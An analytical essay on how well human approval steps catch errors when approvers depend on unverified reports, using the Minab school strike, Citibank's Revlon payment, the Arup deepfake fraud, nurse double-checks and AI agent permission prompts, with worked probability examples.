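# How reliable human approval is when the approver depends on unverified reports

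## What an approver decides and what the approver sees

An approval step holds an action until a named person, the approver, allows it. Armed forces, banks, courts and software teams use such steps for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo. The approver seldom sees the situation directly and instead reads a situation report, which other people or machines have put together from source records such as images, logs and documents. The approver usually has no quick way to check the report against those records, so the value of the approval depends on both the quality of the report and the care with which the approver reads it.

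A report can pass through many people before it reaches the commander who approves an air strike. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), senior US commanders had to use a standard method of estimating civilian damage when they judged whether a strike was necessary and proportionate. Other people supplied nearly everything that went into the estimate. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) kept a database of schools, religious buildings and other sites that forces should avoid hitting. A joint technical group published tables of how far each weapon's effects reach, and specially qualified analysts did the calculation. The 2015 edition also reworded the method's opening question to reflect that confirming the target's identity was not primarily the damage analyst's job. A commander could therefore have a careful estimate of the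 harm around a building and still depend on someone else to identify the building.

A bank officer who releases a payment typically works from a screen showing a payee, an amount and an account number, while the contract for the payment is in another file. The sums can be large. In August 2020 Citigroup, acting as agent for a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to pay $7.8 million in interest and instead paid off the whole $894 million loan, which was not due until 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022), some lenders returned the money, and a lower court let the others keep it until an appeals court reversed that ruling.

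The third example comes from software. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line, e-mail or a browser. Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the developer for permission before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that, on several plans, the software now makes most of these decisions itself by default. A developer who still approves by hand sees the command and perhaps the agent's explanation of it, but has to open the files that the command will alter to see what they contain.

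An approver can do three things: judge whether the action is wanted, check that the facts are right, and take responsibility for the outcome. These are easy to confuse because one signature covers all three. A faulty report makes the factual check fail, but the judgement and the acceptance of responsibility can still look sound.

On the first day of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, American air strikes hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The building had once belonged to a military base. Just Security, a publication on law and national security, reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened.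 The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command, which conducted the attack, reportedly used that label to draw up the strike coordinates without checking it against current imagery.

Suppose the approver of that strike had good military reasons for attacking the base and signed the order. The approver would have been judging a strike on a military building, but the building hit at that address was not military. Anyone who audited the paperwork would still find a legitimate purpose and a responsible officer. Even that officer's responsibility is less clear than the paperwork suggests, because an approver who relied on official data can point to the people who maintained it, and they can reply that they approved nothing. The Straits Times, citing an investigation by Bloomberg News, lists flawed intelligence, outdated imagery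 and over-reliance on artificial intelligence among the causes that Pentagon investigators found. As of October 2026, the Pentagon had not released the investigators' report.

### Four faults of a situation report

A situation report can fail its reader in four ways.

- It is incomplete when it leaves out a fact that would change the decision: a payment request gives the supplier's account number but omits that the number changed yesterday.
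- It is out of date when it was once true and no longer is: the Minab building kept its military label for years after it had become a school.
- It is wrong when it was never true: an AI agent asks to delete a folder of temporary files, and the folder holds the only copy of a customer database.
- It is contradicted by evidence held elsewhere when someone has grounds to doubt it and the approver does not hear of them: US Senator Kaine (2026), in a letter to the defence secretary, cites public reporting that an analyst had questioned the assessment of the Minab site as early as 2019.

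One report can have several of these faults at once, as the two examples from Minab show, but they are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. A date beside each fact would expose an old label, but it wouldn't reveal a fact that was false when someone entered it. Contradiction differs from the other three faults because the disputed report may turn out to be right. The fault is that the approver decides without knowing about the dispute.

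A report can be incomplete because it leaves out doubts, even if it leaves out no facts. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs the conduct of war, requires reasonable certainty that a target is a valid military objective. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* argues that analysts who follow their professional standards should be able to tell the decision-maker what remains uncertain and what else could explain the evidence. A report that gives only the conclusion, "military building", may accurately summarize what the analysts believe, but it is still incomplete because the approver cannot tell from it whether the certainty is reasonable.

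Any of these faults can be invisible in the text the approver reads. A wrong account number has as many digits as the right one, so an approver can read it carefully and still not see that it is wrong.

### Two approval rates

An approver should refuse unsafe requests and approve legitimate ones, so judging whether an approval step works takes two measurements. The unsafe approval rate is the share of unsafe requests that the approver approves, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of legitimate requests that the approver approves.

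Take 100 invented requests, of which 10 are unsafe and 90 legitimate, and give them to three approvers.

| Approver | Unsafe requests approved | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate requests approved | Legitimate approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 of 10 | 100% | 90 of 90 | 100% |
| Refuses everything | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0 of 90 | 0% |
| Checks, with some mistakes | 4 of 10 | 40% | 81 of 90 | 90% |

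An approver can get a perfect score on one measure without reading any requests. Approving everything gives a legitimate approval rate of 100% but stops nothing, while refusing everything gives an unsafe approval rate of zero but halts all work. An organisation that recorded only the rate on which the approver did well could mistake either practice for excellent reviewing.

Simpler statistics don't show the difference. If 10 of 100 requests are unsafe, the approver who allows everything is correct 90% of the time, which is better than the approver who checks and gets 87 right. The overall approval rate has the same problem. Two approvers might each allow 90 of the 100 requests, one by refusing exactly the ten unsafe ones and the other by refusing ten legitimate ones and allowing every unsafe one. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts by Anthropic's count, but that figure alone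 can't show how well they review them.

Which of the three approvers does the least harm depends on how bad an unsafe approval is compared with a needless refusal. If a needless refusal does 1 unit of harm and an unsafe approval does *L* units, then on these 100 requests approving everything does 10*L* units of harm and refusing everything does 90. The imperfect checker, who approves four of the ten unsafe requests and refuses nine safe ones, does 4*L* + 9. The checker does less harm than approving everything once *L* exceeds 1.5, and less than refusing everything until *L* reaches about 20. If nobody checks, approving everything does less harm when *L* is below 9, and refusing everything does less when *L* is above 9.

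### Formal and real authority

Economic theory suggests that an approver who allows everything may be sensible but short of information, rather than lazy or careless. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. At each level, whoever has the information gains real control, even though the right to decide has not moved.

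Their model has a superior, who holds the right to decide, and a subordinate, who looks into possible projects and recommends one. At the start the projects all look alike, and some are bad enough that picking one blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Each of the two can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. The superior's own favourite project would bring her a profit of *B*. The subordinate has a different interest, perhaps an easier job or a better career, so his favourite brings her only *αB* on average. The number *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is then

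*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is what her own investigation costs her. The first term covers the cases in which she learns the facts and chooses for herself. The second covers those in which she does not, the subordinate does, and she accepts his proposal.

In those latter cases, doing nothing brings her zero, a blind choice brings a loss on average, and following the recommendation brings *αB*, which is more than zero, so she follows it. Aghion and Tirole write that a poorly informed principal "optimally rubber-stamps" the proposal. As an invented example, let *B* be 100, *α* 0.6, *E* 0.2 and *e* 0.8. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she expects 20 if she rejects every proposal she cannot assess and 58.4 if she accepts them. If she accepts them, the subordinate in effect makes the decision in 64% of cases, although she could overrule him every time.

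In the model, the better the subordinate's recommendations have been, the less the approver gains from checking the next one. A small increase in *E* is worth (1 − *αe*)*B* to her per unit, which is 52 with the numbers above. If the subordinate becomes both more diligent and more trustworthy, with *α* and *e* at 0.95, that value falls to under 10. She can therefore defer without any lapse of judgement, which distinguishes her deference from automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Her deference also differs from the "approval fatigue" that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, where people who face many prompts stop paying close attention, though an observer would find it hard to tell the two apart.

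Overload and urgency both reduce how much an approver investigates. A superior with too many subordinates has less time to learn about each proposal. A superior who must decide quickly will investigate briefly or, if she trusts the subordinate enough, not at all. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the annual report before becoming involved and then have no time to do anything but accept it.

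In the model, closer checking discourages the subordinate from finding things out, because he puts in less effort when he expects his superior to overrule him. If their interests differ enough, he also has reason to withhold information that would make her checking easier, so an incomplete report can be a rational response to the approval step. Aghion and Tirole limit the point about effort to cases where nobody knows in advance which choice is best. Where both sides already know what misconduct looks like, as with embezzlement, more checking makes the subordinate behave better.

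Two of the model's assumptions fit dangerous actions poorly. The first is that the subordinate learns either everything or nothing, and admits it when he has learned nothing. The label on the Minab building was definite but years old, so it fits neither case. When an approver relies on such an entry, whoever last updated it holds the real authority, and may have updated it long before anyone proposed the action.

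The other assumption is that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing. This is reasonable for many business projects but plainly false for a strike on the wrong building. Aghion and Tirole discuss the exception in a footnote. If one of the projects would cause the superior a loss, and the subordinate's information is "hard", meaning that she can verify it once he shows it to her, she need not rubber-stamp his proposal even when she knows nothing herself. She can withhold approval until he produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. If the information is "soft", meaning that she cannot verify it, she has to decide based on the odds, like the approver who could not tell the ten unsafe requests from the other ninety and had to allow or refuse them all.

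## How much one approver, two approvers or a second source can catch

An approver can stop an unsafe request only if the situation report shows the fault and the approver notices it and acts on it. Coverage, *c*, is the share of unsafe requests whose fault a reader can see in the report. Detection, *d*, is the share of those visible faults that the approver notices and acts on. The approver catches *c* × *d* of the unsafe requests, so the unsafe approval rate is 1 − *cd*.

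Suppose that coverage is 0.6 and detection is 0.8. The approver catches 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the unsafe requests and approves the other 52%. Out of 100 unsafe requests, 40 pass because the report gives no sign of the fault, and 12 pass because the approver overlooks a sign. A perfectly attentive approver would catch the 12 but still approve the 40, so the share of unsafe requests an approver catches can't exceed coverage.

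Training and reminders can reduce the 12 unsafe requests in 100 that pass because the approver misses a fault in the report, while a better report can reduce the 40 that pass because the report omits the fault. If coverage rose to 0.9 and detection stayed the same, 28% of unsafe requests would pass, compared with 40% for a flawless reader of the old report. But a longer report that shows more faults also surrounds each one with more text, so the approver may miss more of them. At a coverage of 0.9, the improvement disappears if detection drops to about 0.53.

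### More approvers or more sources

Suppose that three approvers read the same report, that any one of them can refuse, and that they miss faults independently of one another. If each overlooks a fault that the report shows with probability 0.2, all three overlook it with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. But the report shows only 60% of the faults, so together they catch 0.6 × 0.992, just under 60%, and about 40% of unsafe requests still pass.

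Two approvers do better than these three if each has an independent source, one that does not share the other's data, instruments or assumptions. Suppose both sources have coverage of 0.6 and both approvers have detection of 0.8. Each approver alone would pass 52% of unsafe requests. An unsafe request gets through only if both approvers pass it, which happens in 0.52² = 27% of cases.

| Arrangement | Unsafe requests approved |
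|---|---|
| One approver, one report | 52.0% |
| Two approvers, same report | 42.4% |
| Three approvers, same report | 40.5% |
| Any number of approvers, same report | never below 40.0% |
| Two approvers, an independent source each | 27.0% |

If *n* approvers share a report, they pass a fraction 1 − *c*[1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ] of unsafe requests, which cannot fall below 1 − *c*. If each has an independent source, the fraction is (1 − *cd*)ⁿ, which keeps falling as *n* grows.

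Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the second source, and a single approver could get much of it by reading both sources. She approves 27% of unsafe requests if each source gives her a fresh chance to notice the fault, and 33% if she is tired and would miss the fault in both. Even 33% is better than the result for three people reading one report. A second officer who looked up the Minab building in the same database would have found the same old label, but a current satellite image could have shown the school's entrances. A legal requirement for a second person, such as the EU rule on verification by two people, does not by itself provide a second source.

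Extra approvers also refuse more legitimate requests. If each approves 90% of them and judges independently, two both approve 81% and three all approve 73%. In the earlier example of 100 requests, a second reader of the same report stops about one more unsafe request and causes about eight more needless refusals. With a needless refusal again counted as 1 unit of harm, adding this reader reduces total harm only if an unsafe approval does more than 8.4 units. The threshold is 3.2 for a second approver with an independent source and 38 for a third reader of the same report.

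### When approvers make the same mistake

Independent attention is a generous assumption. People who trained together, use the same manual or hear each other's opinion first tend to overlook the same things. Let *ρ* be the correlation between two approvers' misses: 0 if they are independent, 1 if the two always miss the same faults. Both then overlook a visible fault with probability

(1 − *d*)² + *ρd*(1 − *d*).

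When *d* is 0.8, this is 0.04 if *ρ* is 0 and 0.12 if *ρ* is 0.5. With *ρ* at 0.5, the pair passes 47% of unsafe requests, compared with 52% for one approver alone. When *ρ* is 1, the second approver catches no additional unsafe requests.

Correlation similarly reduces the benefit of separate sources. If the two approvers have a source each and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, they pass almost 40% of unsafe requests instead of 27%. They lose much of their advantage over a crowd of people reading one report.

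Three people approved Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders in August 2020, and all three held the same false belief. The fullest account is the federal appeals court's judgment in *Citibank v. Brigade* (Second Circuit, 2022), which takes its facts nearly verbatim from the trial court. Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan that Revlon had taken out in 2016, collecting the company's payments and passing them on to the lenders. Five of those lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for part of a newer one. Revlon owed those five interest up to the day of the exchange, and for administrative convenience it decided to pay the other lenders their accrued interest too. Nobody intended to repay any principal in cash.

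In Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, the easiest way to carry out the exchange, and perhaps the only way, was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the entire loan. That entry triggered the interest payments. Staff then had to direct the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account", which kept the money inside the bank. Afterwards they could rebuild the loan with the remaining lenders. Most Flexcube payments went to outside parties, so the software sent money out unless the user suppressed the payment.

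At around 4 p.m. on 11 August, the team that processed such loans learned of the exchange and was told to pay the principal to the wash account. Revlon's money for the interest arrived at 4:54 p.m., and the team began processing the payment. Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to review and approve the transaction. A "maker" typed in the payment details, a "checker", who managed the team, reviewed them, and an "approver", a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, made the final check. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, a contractor based in India, but handled only Citibank's business.

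To keep the principal in the bank, the maker had to enter the wash account in three fields of the Flexcube screen, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". The maker, the checker and the approver all believed that the "principal" field was enough. The maker filled in only that field, the checker and the approver saw the entry they expected, and Flexcube sent the lenders their interest and the full outstanding principal, which came from Citibank's own funds. The bank discovered the transfer the next day and asked for the money back.

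The two reviewers may have read the screen with complete care, but only someone who knew the rule about the three fields could have seen the fault. A fourth person with the same belief about the fields would have approved the payment too. A useful second source, such as a line giving the total about to leave the bank, would have let the reviewers test the result without understanding the fields. It would have been hard to overlook that $894 million was far more than the sum Revlon had just sent for interest.

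### When approvers rely on one another

Approvers can also make each other less careful, even if they share no beliefs. If a colleague will catch 80% of visible faults, an approver's own care changes the outcome only for the remaining 20%, so she has less reason to be careful. The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model similarly has less reason to investigate when her subordinate is reliable. But two approvers can both reason this way, and each may check less because she wrongly assumes the other is still checking carefully.

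A second approver stops helping if both approvers relax enough that each one's detection falls from 0.8 to about 0.55, because two independent approvers at that level notice about as many visible faults as one at 0.8. If each drops to 0.5, the pair lets through 55% of unsafe requests, compared with 52% for the single approver. Three approvers do worse than the single one when each drops below about 0.42.

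Hospitals have measured the effect of a second approver more closely than banks or armies have, because many hospitals require two nurses to verify a drug before one of them gives it. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues for ending the requirement, drawing on two studies she led. In one, observers watched 298 nurses in a children's hospital give more than 5,100 doses to more than 1,500 children. For nearly 70% of the doses, hospital policy called for an independent double-check, in which neither nurse tells the other what to expect. Nurses checked independently in 1% of those cases. In 93%, they did a "primed" check, in which one nurse told the other details that the other was supposed to verify.

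A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts. Among doses for which policy required a double-check, the reviewer found 72 errors per 100 doses that received one and 71 per 100 that did not. This is strong evidence that primed checks did little to reduce errors in that hospital. The nurses hardly ever did independent checks, so the study provides no evidence about those.

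In the same study, when a second check was optional, nurses made 29 errors per 100 doses if they asked for one and 37 if they did not. A nurse who asks probably has a particular doubt, which gives the colleague something specific to look for. But the study did not assign these checks at random, so the nurses who asked may have differed from the others in ways the analysis did not capture.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists several reasons nurses prime each other when the policy forbids it: interruptions, crowded rooms, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a sense that the risk is low. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, describes primed checking as a way of meeting the demand for two signatures and calls it "performative at best". One nurse said of a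 repeated dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". She would usually have been correct, but the same reasoning would also lead a checker to approve information that had gone out of date.

Westbrook's second study tested what happens when nurses actually check independently. In a randomised simulation, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour sessions. The drugs they prepared contained planted errors. Each pair spent part of the session single-checking and part double-checking independently, in random order. Single checks caught 66% of the errors and independent double-checks caught 78%.

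If the nurses' misses had been independent, two nurses who each caught 66% would have caught about 89% together. The second nurse added roughly half the improvement that independence predicts, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.5. This estimate assumes that both nurses were equally good and attributes the whole shortfall to correlation, including any part caused by less careful checking.

Among nurses with at least five years in the job, detection rose from 63% with a single check to 83% with an independent double-check. Among those with less experience, it was 73% with a single check and 67% with a double-check, a difference that could be chance. Westbrook attributes the poor results to social loafing, the tendency to try less hard at a shared task, and writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. That figure measures each nurse's own performance.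 The pair together still caught more than a single checker, so the trial supports a narrower conclusion than the word "ineffective" in her title. Her practical objection, that nurses overwhelmingly told the researchers they could not do independent checks on a busy ward, is harder to answer.

Nurses, too, can catch only the errors their check covers. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses treated a simulated patient. One planted error was a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. Seven of the 21 pairs who double-checked caught it, against 2 of the 22 pairs who checked singly. Double-checking helped, but two thirds of the pairs who did it still missed the error. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources, such as a prescription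 and the label on a drip bag. If the prescription is wrong and the label matches it, a nurse cannot find the error by comparing the two, however carefully. The nurse also needs the patient's weight and the correct dose for that weight.

Earlier research does not settle how much double-checking helps. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed thirteen studies, ten of them observational. Only three were of good quality, and one of those three found fewer errors with double-checking.

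### A second source that belongs to the deceiver

Sources can fail together by accident, as when two offices copy one database, or because a deceiver makes them. In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message that appeared to come from its UK-based chief financial officer. According to the South China Morning Post, the message contained instructions to carry out a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024). He then joined a video conference and saw what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

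The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a minister's written reply to a legislator in June 2024, describes what the police believe happened, without naming the company. The fraudsters made the video in advance from clips and voice recordings of the real officer that they found online, so nobody in it could respond to the employee. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message. Within a week the employee had authorised 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totalling about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* adds that the fraudsters also used WhatsApp, e-mail and one-to-one video calls to make the story more credible, and told other employees to attend the meeting.

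The employee had an e-mail, a video meeting with familiar faces and a series of follow-up messages, all in agreement. Their agreement would have been good evidence if they had been independent, but the same people had produced all of them, so the number of channels was no evidence that the request was genuine. The employee had been suspicious before the video meeting, but this false second source seems to have removed his suspicion.

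An approver can avoid this trap by choosing the channel used to confirm the request. Calling the chief financial officer on a number from the company's own directory, rather than one in the suspicious e-mail, would have reached someone outside the fraudsters' control. The Hong Kong Government's list of precautions includes phoning to verify any request for money that comes by video or audio, asking the person on screen to turn their head, and testing them with questions about the conversation. The last two would probably have exposed a recording, but they are weaker than the phone call because the deceiver controls the channel, and software that alters a live image could pass the head-turning test.

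### Two kinds of sensor for nuclear warning

The United States uses independent sources to check warnings of a nuclear attack. Before it launches a retaliatory strike, two different sources must confirm that a ballistic missile is on its way, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. The military calls this requirement dual phenomenology, meaning that the sources must detect different physical phenomena. Satellites detect infrared radiation from the rocket's exhaust, and ground radars detect radio waves reflected by the missile.

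The rule is useful because the two instruments fail in different ways. Sunlight reflected from clouds can resemble a rocket's exhaust to an infrared sensor, but a radar doesn't detect it. Similarly, a fault in a radar's electronics doesn't produce heat in the sky that an infrared sensor could detect. A second infrared satellite offers less protection. In an essay on an instruction of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, the Nautilus Institute mentions the command's reliance on stereo coverage, in which two satellites view the same event. The extra angle helps locate a launch and may expose some reflections, but both satellites still depend on detecting heat.

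Requiring both satellites and radars to confirm an attack reduces false confirmations but leaves more real attacks unconfirmed. Suppose, for illustration, that each type of sensor gives a false alarm in 1% of ambiguous events and misses 5% of real attacks, and that their errors are independent. If either could confirm an attack alone, about 2% of ambiguous events would produce a false confirmation and 0.25% of real attacks would go unconfirmed. If both had to agree, false confirmations would fall to 0.01%, but nearly 10% of real attacks would go unconfirmed. This tradeoff is sensible when acting on a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

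Waiting for the second sensor also uses up some of the time left for a decision. Satellites can detect a launch within moments, but a radar cannot detect the missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. An unnamed Pentagon official told Fox News that commanders have "20 to 30 minutes at most" to work out what to do. That figure is rough, but it shows why a commander cannot keep asking for further sources.

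When a radar is broken or damaged, commanders can keep or waive the rule requiring two confirmations. If they keep it, an attacker who disables one system can prevent the United States from confirming a real attack. If they waive it, a false alarm from a single system could be accepted as a real attack. Strategic Command's measures of its warning systems therefore include reports of outages and backup modes, as the Nautilus Institute describes.

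Radars also have to share information without losing their independence. The official quoted by Fox News warned that systems without a common network might count one missile as twelve because each detects it from a different angle. A common network prevents this miscount, but a fault in it could affect all the radars.

### When another check is worth its cost

Every arrangement in this section catches something, so an organisation needs a way to decide when to stop adding checks. A further check is worth buying when

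*q* × *L* > *k* + *t*.

Here *q* is the chance that the check reveals a fault that nothing else has caught, *L* is the loss that a refusal would then avoid, *k* is the cost of the check and *t* is the cost of the delay. If the check sometimes blocks legitimate actions, the harm from those refusals also belongs on the right-hand side.

The chance *q* is usually much smaller than the checker's detection rate. For example, a third approver may notice 80% of visible faults, but the first two have already noticed nearly all of them. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and that each additional check costs $20 per request in staff time and delay. With the coverage and detection used above, and ignoring needless refusals, the figures are as follows.

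| Additional check | Extra unsafe requests caught per 1,000 requests | Worth $20 if an unsafe approval costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Second approver, same report | 9.6 | $2,100 |
| Third approver, same report | 1.9 | $10,400 |
| Second approver, independent source | 25.0 | $800 |

An independent source would often cost more than a second reader of the same report, since somebody has to take a new photograph or make a phone call. In this example, it could cost about two and a half times as much and still be better value.

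*L* should include only the loss that the check would prevent. For Citibank that was less than the full $894 million, because some lenders returned their share. A better check would have spared the bank two years of litigation and the risk of never recovering the roughly $500 million in dispute before the Second Circuit. That risk was considerable, because the loan had been trading at 20% to 30% of its face value, which gave the lenders a strong reason to keep a full repayment.

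In a study of 37,968 high-risk drug administrations in a children's intensive care unit (Konwinski, 2024, summarised by Patient Safety Solutions), a double-check took 9.7 minutes on average and a single check 1.94. Double-checking did not lower the medication event rate, length of stay or mortality. The study counted events that staff reported, so it missed any errors that nobody noticed. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found fewer errors with double-checking, at 2.12 per 1,000 drugs compared with 2.98 for single checking.

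Together, those figures suggest that 1,000 double-checks take about 129 additional hours and prevent 0.86 errors, or about 150 hours of nursing time per error prevented. This estimate combines different hospitals and patients, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Spending 150 hours might be justified for preventing a fatal dose of chemotherapy, but would be absurd for preventing a mistake with a vitamin tablet.

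This helps explain why experts who disagree about double-checking give partly similar advice. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, whose argument ECRI publishes, considers independent double-checks worth the effort if hospitals use them selectively and properly. Westbrook wants to abolish the general requirement and let nurses decide when a dose needs a second check. Both would limit double-checks to fewer doses, and they differ mainly over who should choose those doses.

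The rule is clearest when a cheap check could prevent a very large loss. Suppose a phone call to Arup's real chief financial officer would have cost HK$100 in staff time. With HK$200 million at stake, the call would have been worth making if it had more than a one in two million chance of exposing a fraud.

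## Checking how old a report is and where its facts came from

The phone call in the Arup case would have checked only whether the chief financial officer wanted the money moved. Most requests depend on several facts, which may come from different records of different ages. An approver with time for only one or two checks first needs to work out which facts have the least support.

The approver, or someone on the approver's staff, can do this in five steps:

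1. List the facts that must be true for the action to be right.
2. Find the source record behind each fact.
3. Find the date on which someone last observed the fact directly.
4. Work out who would know if the fact had changed, and ask them.
5. Check whether confirmations that look separate go back to one record.

As an invented example, a clerk asks a manager to release $400,000 to a supplier for a new machine.

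| Fact that must be true | Source record | Last direct observation | Who would know of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company owes the money | Signed contract | March, at the signing | Purchasing department |
| The machine arrived in working order | Delivery note | Monday, in the warehouse | Warehouse manager |
| The account belongs to the supplier | E-mail giving a new account number | None | The supplier, on the phone number in the contract |

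The account number is the weakest fact because it comes from a single e-mail. The clerk copied it from that e-mail onto the request form, into the payment system and into the covering note, so the three matching entries are only one piece of evidence. The manager should spend the available time phoning the supplier to check the number.

The third step is easy to get wrong because a record can have several dates. A list printed this morning may come from a database entry edited last year, and that entry may be based on a photograph taken ten years ago. Only the date of the photograph shows how much time the fact has had to change.

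Writing the facts down also shows how many an action depends on. If it depends on five, each with an independent 95% chance of still being true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%.

### How quickly old records become wrong

Suppose that 2% of the sites on a target list change their use each year. The chance that a record is wrong after *t* years is then 1 − 0.98ᵗ. For a seven-year-old record, this is 1 − 0.868, or about 13%. In a list of 1,000 records that old, about 130 would describe a use that has since changed.

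| Sites that change use each year | Wrong after 1 year | After 7 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 2% | 2% | 13% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 5% | 30% | 40% | 64% |

Armed forces do use records as old as those in the last column. A former senior intelligence official said in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* that some American targeting data on low-priority places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s.

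The 2% is only an illustration, and the true rate would differ between a missile silo and a rented office. The calculation also counts every change of use, including changes from one military use to another. If one change in ten turns a military site into a civilian one, 13 of the 130 wrong records are for sites that are now civilian, but the calculation can't identify which.

The same formula gives a record an expiry date. At 2% a year, an organisation that accepts a 1% chance of error has to stop using a record about six months after the last observation. If it accepts 5%, it can keep using the record for about two and a half years.

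Approvers often take silence as a sign that nothing has changed, and the strength of that sign depends on how likely they would be to hear of a change. If a site's record has a 13% chance of being wrong, and some office would notice a change and tell the approver 80% of the time, hearing nothing lowers the chance of error to 3%. If the news would reach the approver only 10% of the time, hearing nothing lowers it to just 12%. A second document copied from the old record leaves the chance of error at 13%. An analyst who judges current images correctly 90% of the time, and sees no change in one of the site, lowers it from 13% to below 2%.

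### What outside evidence establishes about Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, on 28 February 2026, resulted from a record that was about a decade out of date. Much of the evidence about the building, the missiles and the dead is public, but the evidence about what went wrong inside the US military comes almost entirely from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

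Satellite images confirm that the building's use changed. The Washington Post (2026) and experts it consulted dated the wall between the school and the neighbouring naval base to 2015, and The New York Times (2026) found a sports field painted on the asphalt and blue and pink walls. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. People without satellite images could also have found the school, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

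Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026) describes the morning of the strike from interviews, videos and human rights reports. News came that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at around 9:40, and school staff telephoned parents to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One man collected his son and offered two young relatives a ride, but they were waiting for their own father. The man heard the explosions about ten minutes after leaving.

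Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 other structures in the adjacent compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. A direct hit by a guided weapon suggests that the school was itself on the target list, rather than hit by a missile that strayed from its target in the base. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States used in the war, striking the base beside the school. Sources quoted by Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike on* said that within a week, the first two stages of the US military's own damage assessment also pointed to an American strike.

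The counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm in war, identified 157 of the dead by name after going through dozens of sources and reconstructing family trees. According to the Associated Press, it puts the full toll at between 157 and 168. Straight Arrow News reported Amnesty's figure, and Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported the Iranian officials' figure for Reuters.

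| Count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, by name | at least 157 | 123 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian state media, in the Associated Press account | 168 | not stated |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen's account | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian officials, in Stewart and Zengerle's account | more than 175 | not stated |

One account of Iranian state media gives 168 as the total, and another gives it as the number of children. Somebody may have copied the number without its definition, a common error when facts pass from a source record into a report. The Airwars list is the best evidence for a minimum, because other people can check each name.

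### What unnamed officials describe

Several news organisations agree on the main failures inside the US military, but many of their sources know about those failures through the same Pentagon investigation, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The fifth step of the procedure may trace those accounts back to one record.

According to The New York Times, officers at US Central Command were responsible for checking the old label they received from the Defense Intelligence Agency. When the agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but they sometimes do not in the first days of a war. Iran's navy had been a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

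In 2019, an analyst examining possible future targets in Iran noticed the changes and entered remarks about the site in a digital tool, according to people familiar with the matter quoted by the Los Angeles Times. The tool wasn't linked to the official database the Pentagon uses to develop its targets, so the remarks never reached commanders. The same building was reviewed again over the years, but nobody corrected the database. A planner who looked only at the date of the last review would have thought the label was much more current than it was.

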